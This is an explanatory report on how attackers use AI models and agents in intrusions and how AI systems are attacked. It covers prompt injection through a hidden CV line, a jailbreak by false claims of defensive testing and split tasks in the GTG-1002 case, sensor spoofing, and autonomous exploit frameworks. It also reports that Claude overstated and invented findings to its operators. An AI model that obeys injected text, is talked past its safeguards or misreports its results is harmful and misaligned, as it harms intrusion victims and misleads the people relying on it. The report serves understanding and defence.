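# Offensive uses of AI in cybersecurity and attacks on autonomous and generative systems

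## Background: how intrusions work, how machines perceive and act, and what kinds of evidence exist

Attackers use AI models to search software for flaws, write malicious code and compose messages that trick people. They also attack AI systems, such as the software that steers a car or a drone, the chatbot on a company's website, or the assistant that reads an employee's email. Researchers, conferences and governments tend to classify both as security rather than safety. To judge what the evidence supports, readers need to know how break-ins, language models and self-driving machines work, and how people learn about attacks.

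### An ordinary intrusion

A break-in at a company usually takes many steps, from a first look at the target to the theft of data or the loss of control. Defenders call this sequence an attack chain. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence firm Lockheed Martin. The intruder studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares a malicious program (weaponization), gets it to the victim (delivery), triggers it through a weakness (exploitation), plants it so that it stays (installation), opens a channel to control it from outside (command and control), and then carries out the goal of the attack (actions on objectives).

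Medusa, a ransomware group, follows this chain using ordinary methods. Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attackers can demand money for the key. The US cybersecurity agency (CISA), the FBI and the health department (HHS) keep a joint advisory on the group, *#StopRansomware* (2025), last updated in August 2026. According to the advisory, Medusa's members buy access from brokers, send phishing messages (messages that trick the recipient into opening a file or giving up a password), or exploit unpatched, newly disclosed flaws in internet-facing systems.

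A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not permit, and an exploit is the code or procedure that takes advantage of it. A zero-day is a vulnerability that attackers exploit before its vendor knows of it or has a fix. In *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), who track zero-days at Google, count a vulnerability as a zero-day if it was exploited before a patch was publicly released. A gang like Medusa can do without zero-days, because once a flaw is public, attackers can read about it and try to write an exploit before owners install the fix.

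Attackers most often got in through exploits, which accounted for 32% of the intrusions that the security firm Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to its *M-Trends 2026 Executive Edition* (2026). Voice phishing, in which the attacker talks an employee or a help desk into granting access, accounted for 11%, and email phishing for 6%.

The intruder now controls one machine, but it is seldom the one they want. They collect passwords and other login credentials and use them to reach more machines. Medusa's members do much of this with legitimate software, including the Remote Desktop Protocol that administrators use to operate computers remotely, so their activity resembles normal office work. Finally, they copy data out, encrypt the systems and threaten to publish what they took. Mandiant found that many ransomware groups now also target backups and the systems that manage logins, because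 a victim who cannot rebuild is more likely to pay. Across all of Mandiant's cases, intruders spent a median of 14 days inside before anyone noticed.

AI matters most to this chain if it reduces the work in the most labor-intensive stages. Rodriguez and colleagues asked ten offensive security experts at Google to estimate how many days each stage of thirteen past attacks would take a median Google expert without AI. On average, weaponization took 36% of the total, reconnaissance 19% and installation 3%. The team defined a bottleneck as any stage that took at least a tenth of the total, and weaponization was a bottleneck in nine of the thirteen attacks.

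Weaponization is largely coding, and reconnaissance is largely reading vulnerability bulletins, staff lists and descriptions of the target's systems. The bottleneck in phishing is writing a message that a particular person will believe. At the end, someone has to read through a large store of stolen files to find the valuable documents. Language models are good at coding, reading and writing. But the thirteen attacks were chosen for exceptional damage, and they include sabotage and espionage by states. A gang that buys its access and uses common utilities probably spends a smaller share of its effort on custom code.

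Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated where AI would help attackers most. They modeled nine kinds of attack and divided each into the tactics of MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They estimated the largest gains in initial access, execution (running the malicious code) and impact (the damage itself). Human experts supplied the figures for only one of the nine attack models, and language models simulating experts supplied the rest. The team advises against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

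### Generative models and agents

A generative model is an AI system trained to produce text, code, images or other output in response to an input. A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast number of examples from across the internet, and in doing so it learns facts, programming languages and writing styles. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some of them. Some companies keep the finished model on their own servers and can close the account of a customer who misuses it. Others publish an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify, so they cannot stop misuse by closing an account.

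An AI agent is a generative model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can act, see the result and choose the next step. A model in a chat window only produces text, and a person has to act on it. Rodriguez and colleagues used a very simple agent in their tests. A controlling program gave the model a description of the task. The model then wrote one command, the program ran it on a computer and returned the output, and the cycle repeated up to thirty times. Commercial agents add web browsers, memory and other software, but they use the same loop.

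The loop takes the person out of the small decisions, which are most of the decisions in an intrusion. It also means that the agent's own mistakes can end the attack. If an attack needs twenty steps and an agent that can't recover from errors gets each step right 95% of the time, it will finish about 36% of its attempts (0.95 to the twentieth power). At 99% per step, it will finish about 82%. A small gain in reliability therefore greatly increases the share of attacks completed, and so does the ability to notice an error and try something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, reported in February 2026 that agents broke down in long attacks by running irrelevant commands, losing track of where they were and failing to recover from simple errors.

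Agents also inherit a weakness from their language models, which receive instructions and the material they work on as one run of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which David C wrote for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. One candidate hides a line in his CV telling the model to approve him. The recruiter meant the CV as data, but nothing in the model marks it as data, so the hidden line can steer the output just as the recruiter's request does. This attack, called prompt injection, places instructions in material a model reads so that the model follows the attacker instead of its user or operator.

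Databases once had a similar problem, SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form ran as a command. Programmers can prevent it by passing the user's text separately, as data that the database never executes. A language model has no such separation, so David C thinks prompt injection may never have a complete fix. He compares the model to a deputy whom a stranger can trick into using his powers for the stranger. The possible harm depends on what the model can do. A model that only scores CVs can let in a poor candidate, while an agent with access to email and company files can do much more harm.

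### Machines that sense and act

Self-driving cars, ground robots and drones all run some version of the same cycle of sensing, perceiving, planning and acting. Perception software identifies objects in the sensor readings, such as a cyclist eight metres ahead, while localization software works out where the machine itself is. Planning software predicts how nearby objects will move and picks a path, and control software turns the path into steering, braking or rotor speed. In *SoK* ("systematization of knowledge"), a survey of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found this architecture in all three kinds of machine, with differences of emphasis. Drones rely on motion sensors to stay upright, and one widely used autopilot corrects the aircraft 400 times a second. Cars combine many sensors to stay in their lane.

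Each stage takes the output of the stage before it as correct, a point central to *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a survey of 48 studies on cars. An attacker who corrupts the first stage may therefore not need to touch the others. The first stage is open to the outside world by design. An attacker can alter the scene, for instance with a sticker on a road sign, to create an adversarial example, which is an input altered on purpose so that a model misreads it. Sensor spoofing instead feeds the sensor a false signal, such as a fake satellite position or a fake laser return. An attacker can also break in through the vehicle's network connection, which is an intrusion of the kind described above.

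Combining sensors makes deception harder. In one common arrangement, the software projects the lidar's box around an object onto the camera image (lidar is a laser scanner that measures distance). If the overlap between this box and the camera's box, divided by the total area the two cover, exceeds a set threshold, the software treats them as one object. It may therefore reject a false laser return that has no match in the camera image. But the matching rule's behaviour is known, and Khan and colleagues warn that an attacker who coordinates false signals to several sensors can make the check confirm a false detection.

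An attack can deceive a sensor and still have no effect. A survey by Zhang and colleagues considers an attacker who uses false laser returns to make a car detect a vehicle that does not exist. To cause an emergency stop directly, the phantom would have to appear very close, which is difficult to achieve against modern lidars. A more distant phantom that persists and moves is easier to produce, and the car's prediction software may then calculate that the two paths are about to cross. Any harm would then result from the prediction software, which the attacker never accessed, so a test of the lidar alone would miss it. The survey excludes vehicles in which a single network turns sensor readings directly into driving commands, and its account of how errors spread may not apply to them.

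### Threat models

A claim that an attack works means little unless we know what the attacker started with. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they want, and what they can see and change. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) describes the same situation from the defender's side, in terms of an asset worth protecting, an adversary and a vulnerability.

Suppose a criminal group wants a ransom from a hospital and pays for access to a commercial AI model. The group can see whatever the hospital exposes to the internet and can message its staff, but it has no inside knowledge of the network, and the model's developer may notice the misuse and close the account. A test that lets the model read the target's source code provides little evidence of what this group could do.

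An attacker at the roadside might send false laser returns to a passing autonomous car to try to make it brake. The attacker can change what the car's lidar receives for the few seconds the car is in range, but cannot touch its software and may not know which model it runs. Many experiments assume the attacker knows the model, so their results describe a stronger attacker than this one.

The job applicant with the doctored CV is the attacker in a threat model for generative systems. He wants an interview and controls one document, but he can't see the recruiter's instructions and probably can't see the outcome of any earlier attempt. A user who types directly into the chatbot is better placed because they can try again as often as the service allows.

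Most researchers distinguish safety from security by whether there is an adversary, treating accidents and design faults as safety problems and deliberate attacks as security problems. Others dispute this distinction. *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026) sets out one alternative based on the direction of harm, in which safety covers harm the system does to its surroundings and security covers harm the surroundings do to the system.

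### Kinds of evidence

Two of the best-known sources on break-ins have disagreed about how intruders most often get in. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), exploited flaws overtook stolen credentials as the most common first entry for the first time in 19 years in the latest breach report from the telecoms company Verizon. Underhill (2026), in *2026 Verizon DBIR*, gives the shares as 31% and 13%. Mandiant has ranked exploits first for six years running. Both firms may be right, because Verizon pools incidents from many sources while Mandiant counts its own investigations, so they are looking at different victims.

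Case reports are also incomplete because intruders destroy evidence and logs expire. Mandiant describes a family of intrusions that lasted 393 days on average, while organisations commonly keep their logs for 90 days, so the record of the first entry is gone by the time anyone looks. Counts of attacks have all the same problems. They also rise when defenders get better at noticing attacks, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* is cautious about attributing a rise in reported attacks to AI.

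Controlled tests avoid the problem of missing records because the experimenter sees everything. Many use capture-the-flag tasks, security puzzles that the player solves by exploiting a planted flaw to retrieve a hidden string. A more ambitious test uses a cyber range, a simulated network in which an agent can attempt a whole intrusion. Scores come out too high if the puzzles were in the model's training data, and too low if the testers fail to draw out its full abilities or if it gets stuck on something a human partner would fix in a minute. For vehicles, Khan and colleagues found little testing under real conditions and few studies of attacks on several sensors at once.

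| Kind of evidence | What it can show | Typical blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Case reports | How a particular intrusion unfolded | Wiped or missing logs; one firm's clients or users |
| Counts | Trends in attacks that defenders detect and disclose | Undetected attacks; better detection looks like more attacks |
| Controlled tests | What an agent can do under fixed conditions | Simplified targets, often without active defenders |
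| Trials with people | Whether AI changes what people achieve or fall for | Volunteers and set tasks stand in for real attackers and victims |
| Laboratory and road experiments | That an attack on a sensor or model is possible | Fooling one component may not harm the whole system |
| Field records | What has happened to vehicles, robots and AI services in use | Operators choose what to publish; an attack can look like a malfunction |
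| Definitions | What an author or institution means by a word | How common or harmful the attacks are |
| Documents of conference practice | Where organisers and authors file a topic | Whether the filing makes sense |

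## Case reports: intrusions in which attackers used generative models

The share of the work done by models varies widely across documented intrusions. Some attackers ask a chatbot for help with one step and do the rest themselves, while others start an agent and come back hours later to read its findings. Observers also see different parts of an intrusion. A company that runs a model can read what an attacker typed into it but usually can't see inside the victim's network. An incident responder can examine the victim's machines but often has to infer from traces that a model was used. Government agencies depend largely on what victims tell them. Most of the companies that publish these cases sell AI, cybersecurity, or both.

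### Models as assistants

Google runs the Gemini models, so it can examine the accounts that attackers use, and it owns Mandiant, whose investigators work inside breached networks. Its threat researchers combine evidence from both in a quarterly series. In the May 2026 edition, *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), they found that attackers mostly use language models as everyone else does, for research and troubleshooting.

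Some attackers asked for the staff hierarchies of finance, security and personnel departments at large companies, along with those companies' outside suppliers. Attackers can use this information to write a phishing message that someone with administrator rights will believe. One attacker tried to learn the exact make and model of a particular person's computer and asked the AI to find photographs of the person using it. People running influence operations used models for research, writing and localization (adapting material for another language or country), though Google saw no breakthrough in their capabilities as a result.

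Other attackers wanted help with vulnerabilities. A group that Google labels UNC2814 falsely told Gemini that it was a security expert auditing a router. Google considers this a simple jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Another group, APT45, sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyze known flaws and check whether published exploits for them worked. Google thinks the resulting collection of exploits would have been impractical to manage without AI.

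Attackers also use models to write code. Russia-linked intruders used two malicious programs, CANFAIL and LONGSTREAM, against Ukrainian organisations. Both contain large amounts of harmless code that a model wrote as camouflage. LONGSTREAM checks the computer's daylight-saving setting 32 times, and CANFAIL has comments marking the blocks of code that do nothing.

In all these cases a person still decided what to do with the answer. Google can see what attackers ask Gemini, but it finds it much harder to tell whether the answers contributed to a break-in, and it can't see what attackers ask a competitor's model.

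### Malware that calls a model while it runs

Google reported in its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025) that attackers had begun to deploy malware that uses AI during an operation and alters its own behaviour as it runs. Two early examples, PROMPTFLUX and HONESTCUE, request new or disguised code from Gemini. Antivirus software often recognises malware by fixed patterns, so a program that keeps changing its code is harder to detect. Google described much of this work as experimental.

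The model has a larger role in PROMPTSPY, an Android backdoor first identified by the security firm ESET. A backdoor is a hidden program that lets an outsider operate the device. Early reports focused on how PROMPTSPY used Gemini to stay pinned in the phone's list of recent apps, but Google's researchers analyzed the program and found a more general design.

PROMPTSPY reads a structured description of everything visible on the screen, including the position of each button, and sends it to a small Gemini model together with a goal. The model returns an action, such as a tap or a swipe, and its coordinates. The malware then imitates the gesture. This is the agent loop described earlier, with a phone screen in place of a command line. It is probably more flexible than a fixed script, which may press the wrong thing on a phone with a different layout. Because the program receives its goal separately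 from its standing instructions, Google thinks its makers meant it for many kinds of task.

Many of PROMPTSPY's functions work without AI. It can record the victim's PIN or unlock pattern and replay it later. If the victim tries to uninstall it, it covers the button with an invisible overlay that blocks taps. The operators can also replace the keys the program uses to access Gemini, so blocking one account won't necessarily stop it. Google disabled the assets behind the operation and found no app containing PROMPTSPY in its own store. Google's analysis shows what the program was built to do, but not how many phones it reached or how well the model performed on them.

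### A zero-day exploit developed with AI

Google's May 2026 report also described the first time its researchers had identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that they believe was developed with AI. Several prominent criminals planned to use it against many targets at once. The exploit was a script that bypassed two-factor authentication, a second check after the password, in a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. An attacker would still have needed a valid username and password. Google told the tool's developers about the flaw and thinks it may have stopped the campaign before the criminals could use the exploit.

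The argument that AI was involved is based on how the script was written. It contained many explanatory notes like those in a tutorial, neat help menus, and a severity score for the vulnerability that a model had apparently made up. A criminal writing by hand has little reason to add any of these. Google has "high confidence" that a model helped both to find the flaw and to write the exploit, and doesn't think the model was Gemini.

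The evidence that AI wrote the script is stronger than the evidence that AI found the flaw, because the script would look the same if a person had found the flaw and then asked a model to write it. Google also points to the type of flaw. The developer had written an exception into the code that contradicted the rule requiring a second check. Automated tools that look for crashes or mishandled input tend to miss such a mistake because nothing malfunctions. A language model can infer what the developer meant to enforce and detect the contradiction, but so can a patient human, so this argument makes AI discovery plausible without establishing it. Later press coverage called this the first "confirmed" case, though Google had said only "we believe".

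### GTG-1002: an espionage campaign run largely by an agent

In the best-known case, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected a spying operation in mid-September 2025 by a group it calls GTG-1002 and attributes to the Chinese state. Over the next ten days, the company mapped the operation, banned accounts as it found them, and notified victims and authorities. It published its findings that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025).

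The group targeted roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Its operators had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A human entered a target, and the framework split the attack into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of Claude. The tools were mostly open-source programs that security testers use, such as network scanners and password crackers. The group wrote its own code to connect them to the model.

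Anthropic trains Claude to refuse this sort of work. The operators got around the training by giving Claude tasks that each looked legitimate in isolation. They also posed as employees of real cybersecurity firms and told Claude that it was taking part in a defensive test. The deception lasted long enough for them to launch the campaign, but the sustained activity eventually exposed it.

Claude then carried out most of the attack chain. It mapped the targets' networks, looked for vulnerabilities, and wrote and tested exploits. Once inside, it collected credentials, determined which systems each one gave access to, and moved from machine to machine. At one technology company it searched databases, extracted data and sorted the results by intelligence value. It kept records throughout so that one operator could take over from another. Anthropic found signs that the group later passed its access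 to other teams.

Humans chose the targets and kept control at a few points. They approved the move from looking at a target to attacking it, the use of stolen credentials to go further into a network, and the final choice of what to take. Anthropic gives two worked examples of how the hours divided:

| Part of the attack | Claude's work | Human's work |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and exploiting a flaw | 1–4 hours of scanning, analysis, writing and testing | 2–10 minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack |
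| Extracting a database | 2–6 hours of mapping, copying and sorting | 5–20 minutes reviewing the results and approving what to take |

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the "tactical" work, based on the number, speed and pattern of requests. At its peak the operation made several requests per second, far too many for a person typing. The estimate is less exact than it sounds because Anthropic didn't define a unit of tactical work. Humans accounted for somewhere between 1 and 14% of the time in the two examples, but they would account for a far higher share of the decisions that committed the group to an attack.

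The campaign succeeded in only a handful of cases, or about one target in seven if a handful means four or five. Claude often overstated its findings to its operators and sometimes invented them, reporting credentials that did not work or presenting public information as a major discovery. The operators therefore had to check every result, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

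Anthropic called the campaign the first documented cyberattack carried out largely without human intervention at scale. It also claimed that this was the first time an AI agent had gained access to confirmed high-value targets to gather intelligence. The words "largely" and "at scale" are important qualifiers in the first claim, given how much humans had to approve.

### The missing indicators

Some security researchers objected that Anthropic had published no technical indicators (internet addresses, file fingerprints and similar traces that let other defenders search their own logs for the same intruder). Anthropic's report indeed contains none, and it does not name the victims or the products that the group exploited. Outsiders cannot use it to check the attribution to China, the number of successes or the 80 to 90% figure.

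Anthropic also had an interest in the story, because it sells AI and concluded from the case that defenders need AI. But the report is awkward for the company, since it describes an attacker who used a cover story to get around Claude's safety training. Anthropic acknowledged that it could see only the use of Claude, so it knew much more about the commands than about what happened elsewhere.

Other investigators have since documented comparable attacks from different evidence. Trend Micro, a security company, found a misconfigured server belonging to a campaign it calls SHADOW-AETHER-040. The server exposed the attacker's conversations with an AI agent. According to those conversations, the attacker compromised six Mexican government bodies between 27 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, using the agent throughout the attack chain. The attacker also targeted private companies in finance, aviation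 and retail. Talos, a security research group, described a Chinese-speaking attacker who used agentic AI in its operations after the initial break-in.

Neither case confirms any detail about GTG-1002, so critics can still object that Anthropic asked to be taken at its word. The later cases do mostly resolve the doubt about whether a model could have done all this. Trend Micro's evidence is also better for judging who did what, because a conversation shows the attacker's instructions, while a request rate shows only that no human could have been typing.

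### Credential theft in under six hours

In the second quarter of 2026, Mandiant's investigators found an operation in which an attacker, probably after money, broke into one organisation's cloud infrastructure and used it as a base. Google published the case in September. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker built the rest of the operation from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for agents, with plain text files as playbooks. The agents scanned other organisations for weaknesses, stole thousands of credentials, handled errors and changed IP addresses, all without an operator. Their traffic looked harmless because it came from a legitimate company's addresses.

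Press accounts differ slightly on what the six hours covered. CyberInsider applies the figure to building and launching the credential theft, while ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* also includes the initial compromise of the cloud system. Either way, a person assembled the framework and wrote or at least supplied its instructions, and the agents did the repetitive work. Google's researchers thought the techniques were familiar but were impressed by how quickly and independently the agents chained them together.

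Google found a related system, named "Recon", on another attacker's exposed server. It stored the agents' instructions and accumulated knowledge in files. A dashboard added later could sort and validate more than 23,800 stolen secrets, including credentials for cloud and AI services. When GTG-1002's operators used Claude to check stolen credentials, they had trouble with invented results.

Google said in September that it had not seen attackers use a fully autonomous pipeline against real targets. A China-linked espionage group had tried to build an agent that would choose and perform the early steps of an intrusion, but had not succeeded.

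### ARTEX, CyberStrikeAI and other ready-made frameworks

By the autumn, attackers could use what security agencies call an agentic offensive framework instead of assembling their own system. Such a framework is a software package that connects a language model to hacking tools and manages the steps between them. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to break into their systems and report how they did it, use these frameworks, but they work just as well for attackers who have no permission. At the end of October, Google's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) gave guidance on defending against intrusions that use ARTEX and similar frameworks.

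Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considers ARTEX the predominant framework currently in use. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, adds that attackers reportedly used it to compromise the European Commission. The agency attributes the low cost of these attacks largely to freely available frameworks combined with cheap open-weight models, or with illegally resold access to commercial ones. When attackers run an open-weight model on their own machines, no company can read their prompts the way Anthropic read GTG-1002's, so investigators have to rely on evidence from the victim.

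According to the British agency, the attackers exploit no new kinds of weakness, and their agents' tools offer nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get. The agents quickly and persistently find passwords that programmers left in shared code, systems with default logins or none, and badly configured cloud services. Italy's national incident response team reported that in cases it observed directly, autonomous agents had broken into a large number of systems within a few hours. The team added that these intrusions are hard to spot because each action on its own resembles normal traffic, so a defender has to notice the order, frequency and origin of many actions together.

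Dekel and Fakterman (2026), of the security company Palo Alto Networks, report a more encouraging finding about detection in *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*. They tracked campaigns in which agents used standard tools to automate intrusions on several platforms, and found that the agents left distinctive traces. This finding is compatible with the earlier one if a single request looks normal but the whole sequence looks unlike anything a person would do.

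*Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* (Riley, 2026) describes two attackers who used frameworks to automate separate steps of live operations rather than whole operations. Google saw one attacker use CAIRN during an intrusion at a US aerospace organisation. The other customised PentAGI and used it from late August to early October to scan a wide range of organisations in Asia for vulnerabilities.

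### The Swiss cases

The clearest official account of such attacks, though brief, comes from Switzerland. On 24 November 2026 its National Cyber Security Centre published *Cyberattacks involving AI agents*, an advisory about the first confirmed cases in the country. Attackers had used agentic frameworks against companies and operators of critical infrastructure in at least two sectors, and had got in in every case the agency then knew of. The agents searched for weaknesses, chose tools, judged the results and planned the next step, and they could switch methods when a defence stopped one.

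Two days later, Florian Schütz, the agency's director, told the public broadcaster SRF that there had been five confirmed attacks, four of them successful. Three had targeted critical infrastructure, and two of those had succeeded without causing major disruption. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) notes that neither the advisory nor the interview explains why the count changed. The simplest explanation is that the agency learned of a failed attack after writing its advisory.

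The four successes in five reported cases can't be used to estimate how often such attacks succeed, because the victims came forward voluntarily, and an organisation is much more likely to notice and report a break-in than an attempt that its ordinary defences stopped. There may have been hundreds of unreported failures. The Swiss agency named ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI as examples of available frameworks but did not identify the tools used in the five cases, and nobody has publicly identified the attackers.

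The agency has no product to sell, though it does want companies to follow its advice, which includes installing critical updates on internet-facing systems within 24 hours. Constantin (2026), in *Swiss cyber chief*, reports the agency's reasoning that agents "cannot get into a system" that has no flaw, which is also true of human intruders. The advice is harder to follow than it sounds because attackers can now use the updates to find the flaws they fix.

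### exploit_agent: from patch to intrusion without a person

When a software company releases a fix for a vulnerability, anyone can compare the new code with the old, and the changed lines point to the flaw. Skilled attackers have long used patches this way. Security professionals call a flaw at this stage an n-day because it has been public for some number of days.

In November 2026 Google reported that it had found an automated system for exploiting patched flaws in web software, which its researchers named exploit_agent. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes several linked AI agents running on both leading commercial models and models hosted by the attackers. The system continuously compared versions of widely used web software. When a patch appeared, it inferred the flaw, drafted an exploit and ran it against targets,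 with no human approval between steps.

The evidence came from a staging server that the operators had left exposed. It held the framework's code and data taken from victims, which suggested that the operators were interested in French media, entertainment and education websites. It also held scripts for guessing passwords and for installing webshells, small programs that an intruder places on a web server to send it commands. One script deleted rival attackers' webshells. Comments in the code were in Russian, and one was an instruction to whoever set up the system to put the access keys in the configuration file, not in the chat. Google therefore described the operators as Russian-speaking but named no group or government.

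GTG-1002's operators had to approve each move from reconnaissance to attack, and exploit_agent removed that step. It may also have had less trouble with false claims of success, because a program can check whether an exploit worked, while a model can easily misjudge whether a stolen document is important.

News reports differed on what made the attack a first. Otto reported it as the first cyberattack that AI ran with no human at any stage of the intrusion. Riley made a narrower claim, that attackers had for the first time used an AI framework to turn patches into exploits with no human in the loop. Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation" for the first time. People still built exploit_agent, supplied its keys and started it. In September, CyberInsider reported, Google had said that it knew of no autonomous pipeline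 for finding and exploiting *zero-days* in real attacks. The exploit_agent case doesn't change that, because the system worked on flaws that vendors had already fixed. Google suspects that attackers may find patched flaws more efficient, because the model can use the patch to locate the flaw.

Google found that fully automated attacks are easier to detect because agents running without restraint leave many traces. Much of what attackers produce with AI also doesn't work. On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by a large part of the web, fixed two vulnerabilities. Hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days, but most were useless and probably written by AI.

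On the day Google presented its findings, its *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promoted the company's own AI defence product as the answer to them. The victim data and code on the server are still much stronger evidence than the style of a script, which was most of the evidence Google had in May. But only Google's researchers have described the server first-hand, and both news reports draw on their account.

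### How common, and compared with what?

Google's "Recon" server, Trend Micro's Mexican case and exploit_agent all came to light because somebody left a server open. Cases found this way overrepresent careless attackers, who are also easier to detect because unsupervised agents are noisy. A competent group that used a model quietly, kept its servers closed and checked each step might leave no sign of AI. SiliconANGLE reports that one suspected China-linked group has apparently run open-weight models inside the cloud systems it broke into, so no model provider sees its prompts.

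Investigators can also see AI use where there was none, because they sometimes infer it from tidy code or speed, and neither is conclusive. The security firm GreyNoise, for instance, tracked a campaign in the late summer of 2026 that hit hundreds of organisations through flaws in print-management software. The attackers are believed to have built their exploits with language models, but this belief is far less conclusive than a recovered conversation with a model would be. The label "AI-assisted" is also becoming less informative. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat group, now assumes that every attacker uses AI in some capacity. If he is right, the label applies both to exploit_agent and to a criminal who used a chatbot to correct his spelling.

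It is harder still to say what AI changed. GTG-1002 was, on Anthropic's account, well resourced and professionally run, and such a group could presumably have used more staff instead of AI to attack 30 organisations. Anybody with a scanner could have found the weaknesses that the British agency lists. Fast automated attacks also predate language models. In 2017 the WannaCry worm spread around the world within a day by repeating one exploit. Unlike a worm, agents can adapt to each network they enter, which used to take a person. But investigators can study only the attack that took place. They can use the logs of the six-hour operation to count the credentials the agents took, but not to work out how many the same attacker would have taken working by hand for a week.

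## Counts: how many attacks are reported and how fast flaws are exploited

A case report describes one attack and gives little idea of how common such attacks are. To find that out, researchers have counted published reports of attacks that used AI, flaws that attackers exploited, and visitors to decoy servers.

### Published reports of attacks that used AI

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) is an online database of cyberattacks in which the attackers used AI. Each entry covers one operation publicly reported by AI companies, security firms, governments or journalists. By 17 November 2026 it held 289 entries: 5 from 2023, 27 from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 177 from 2026. The maintainers define an attack broadly, so the total includes more than break-ins. For example, it includes a deepfake video call aimed at the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong and a romance scam that used AI images of Brad Pitt.

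The maintainers grade the evidence that AI was involved:

| Grade | What it requires | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | The model provider, victim, a government or main investigator states that AI was used and has evidence such as recovered prompts | 146 |
| Strong | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as the style of the code | 110 |
| Suspected | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or the attacker's own claim | 33 |

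"Confirmed" here means that someone with direct evidence said so, whether or not anyone else checked. Anthropic's account of GTG-1002 meets this definition, although outsiders can't verify it.

The maintainers also record how much of each attack the AI carried out. It ran 25 attacks on its own and 67 semi-autonomously, and it assisted a human in the other 197. The first two groups together make up none of the 27 reports from 2024, 13 of the 80 from 2025 (16%) and 79 of the 177 from 2026 (45%).

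Part of this rise could come from changes in what publishers consider worth reporting. A criminal who used a chatbot to write a script was news in 2024. By the autumn of 2026, Google's chief analyst assumed that every attacker used AI, and a security firm had little reason to write up such a case. The database has 67 assisted attacks for 2025 and 98 for 2026, but it may have captured a much smaller fraction of the real number in 2026 than in 2025.

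Suppose that in 2026 publishers skipped half of the assisted attacks they would have reported a year earlier. With those added back, there would be 196 assisted attacks, and the share in which AI did the attack work would drop from 45% to 29%. To bring the share back to 16%, there would have to be about 407 assisted attacks, so publishers would have skipped about three out of every four. That seems like a lot, so some of the rise is probably real. But publishers may also have become keener to look for agents and to describe attacks as autonomous, which would inflate the count of 79 attacks in which AI did the work.

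One publisher's habits can strongly affect the counts, because only 57 of the 289 entries have two or more independent publishers. Another 201 have one, and the maintainers know of the remaining 31 only through an incident database. A single announcement can also create several entries. Five of the 27 entries for 2024 are state-linked groups that OpenAI and Microsoft named together that February. Incident databases also have gaps. MIT, which runs a tool that classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, cautions that the database contains only what people chose to submit.

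### Flaws that attackers exploited

Counts of exploited flaws depend less on whether AI seemed newsworthy. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, up from 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. Annual totals from 2023 to 2025 had shown no such jump, although attackers could use chatbots in all three years. Charrier and colleagues tracked 100 zero-days in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025.

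August's figure would be too high to be random variation if zero-days appeared independently. At an average of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would occur about once in 440 months. But zero-days don't appear independently, because an attack on a phone may need three or more flaws in a row, and each adds one to the count. Charrier and colleagues noted that such chains had inflated the 2025 figure for mobile devices, and that researchers had become better at recovering whole chains instead of fragments.

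Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published in September, covers a wider set of exploited flaws, including those that attackers used only after a patch was out. It concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Greig (2026), in *Google*, reports that attackers exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Google attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into weapons "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

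This explanation fits poorly with the zero-day count. If the figure of 11 a month covers January to July, Google counted about 99 zero-days in eight months, equal to 70% of the 141 exploited flaws. The 90 zero-days in 2025 equal 71% of that year's 127 exploited flaws, which suggests that zero-days grew about as fast as exploited flaws overall. The comparison is rough because the two counts may follow different rules and Google revises its figures when it learns of older attacks.

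Other organisations get very different totals. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) found that confirmed exploitation of newly disclosed, severe flaws rose from 71 to 146 in 2025. Garrity (2026), in *State of Exploitation 2026*, counted 884 flaws of any severity for the security company VulnCheck.

| Source | What was counted for 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Charrier and colleagues | Zero-days | 90 |
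| Greig, citing Google | Flaws disclosed and exploited that year | 127 |
| Rapid7 | Newly disclosed severe flaws with confirmed exploitation | 146 |
| Garrity | Flaws with first evidence of exploitation that year | 884 |

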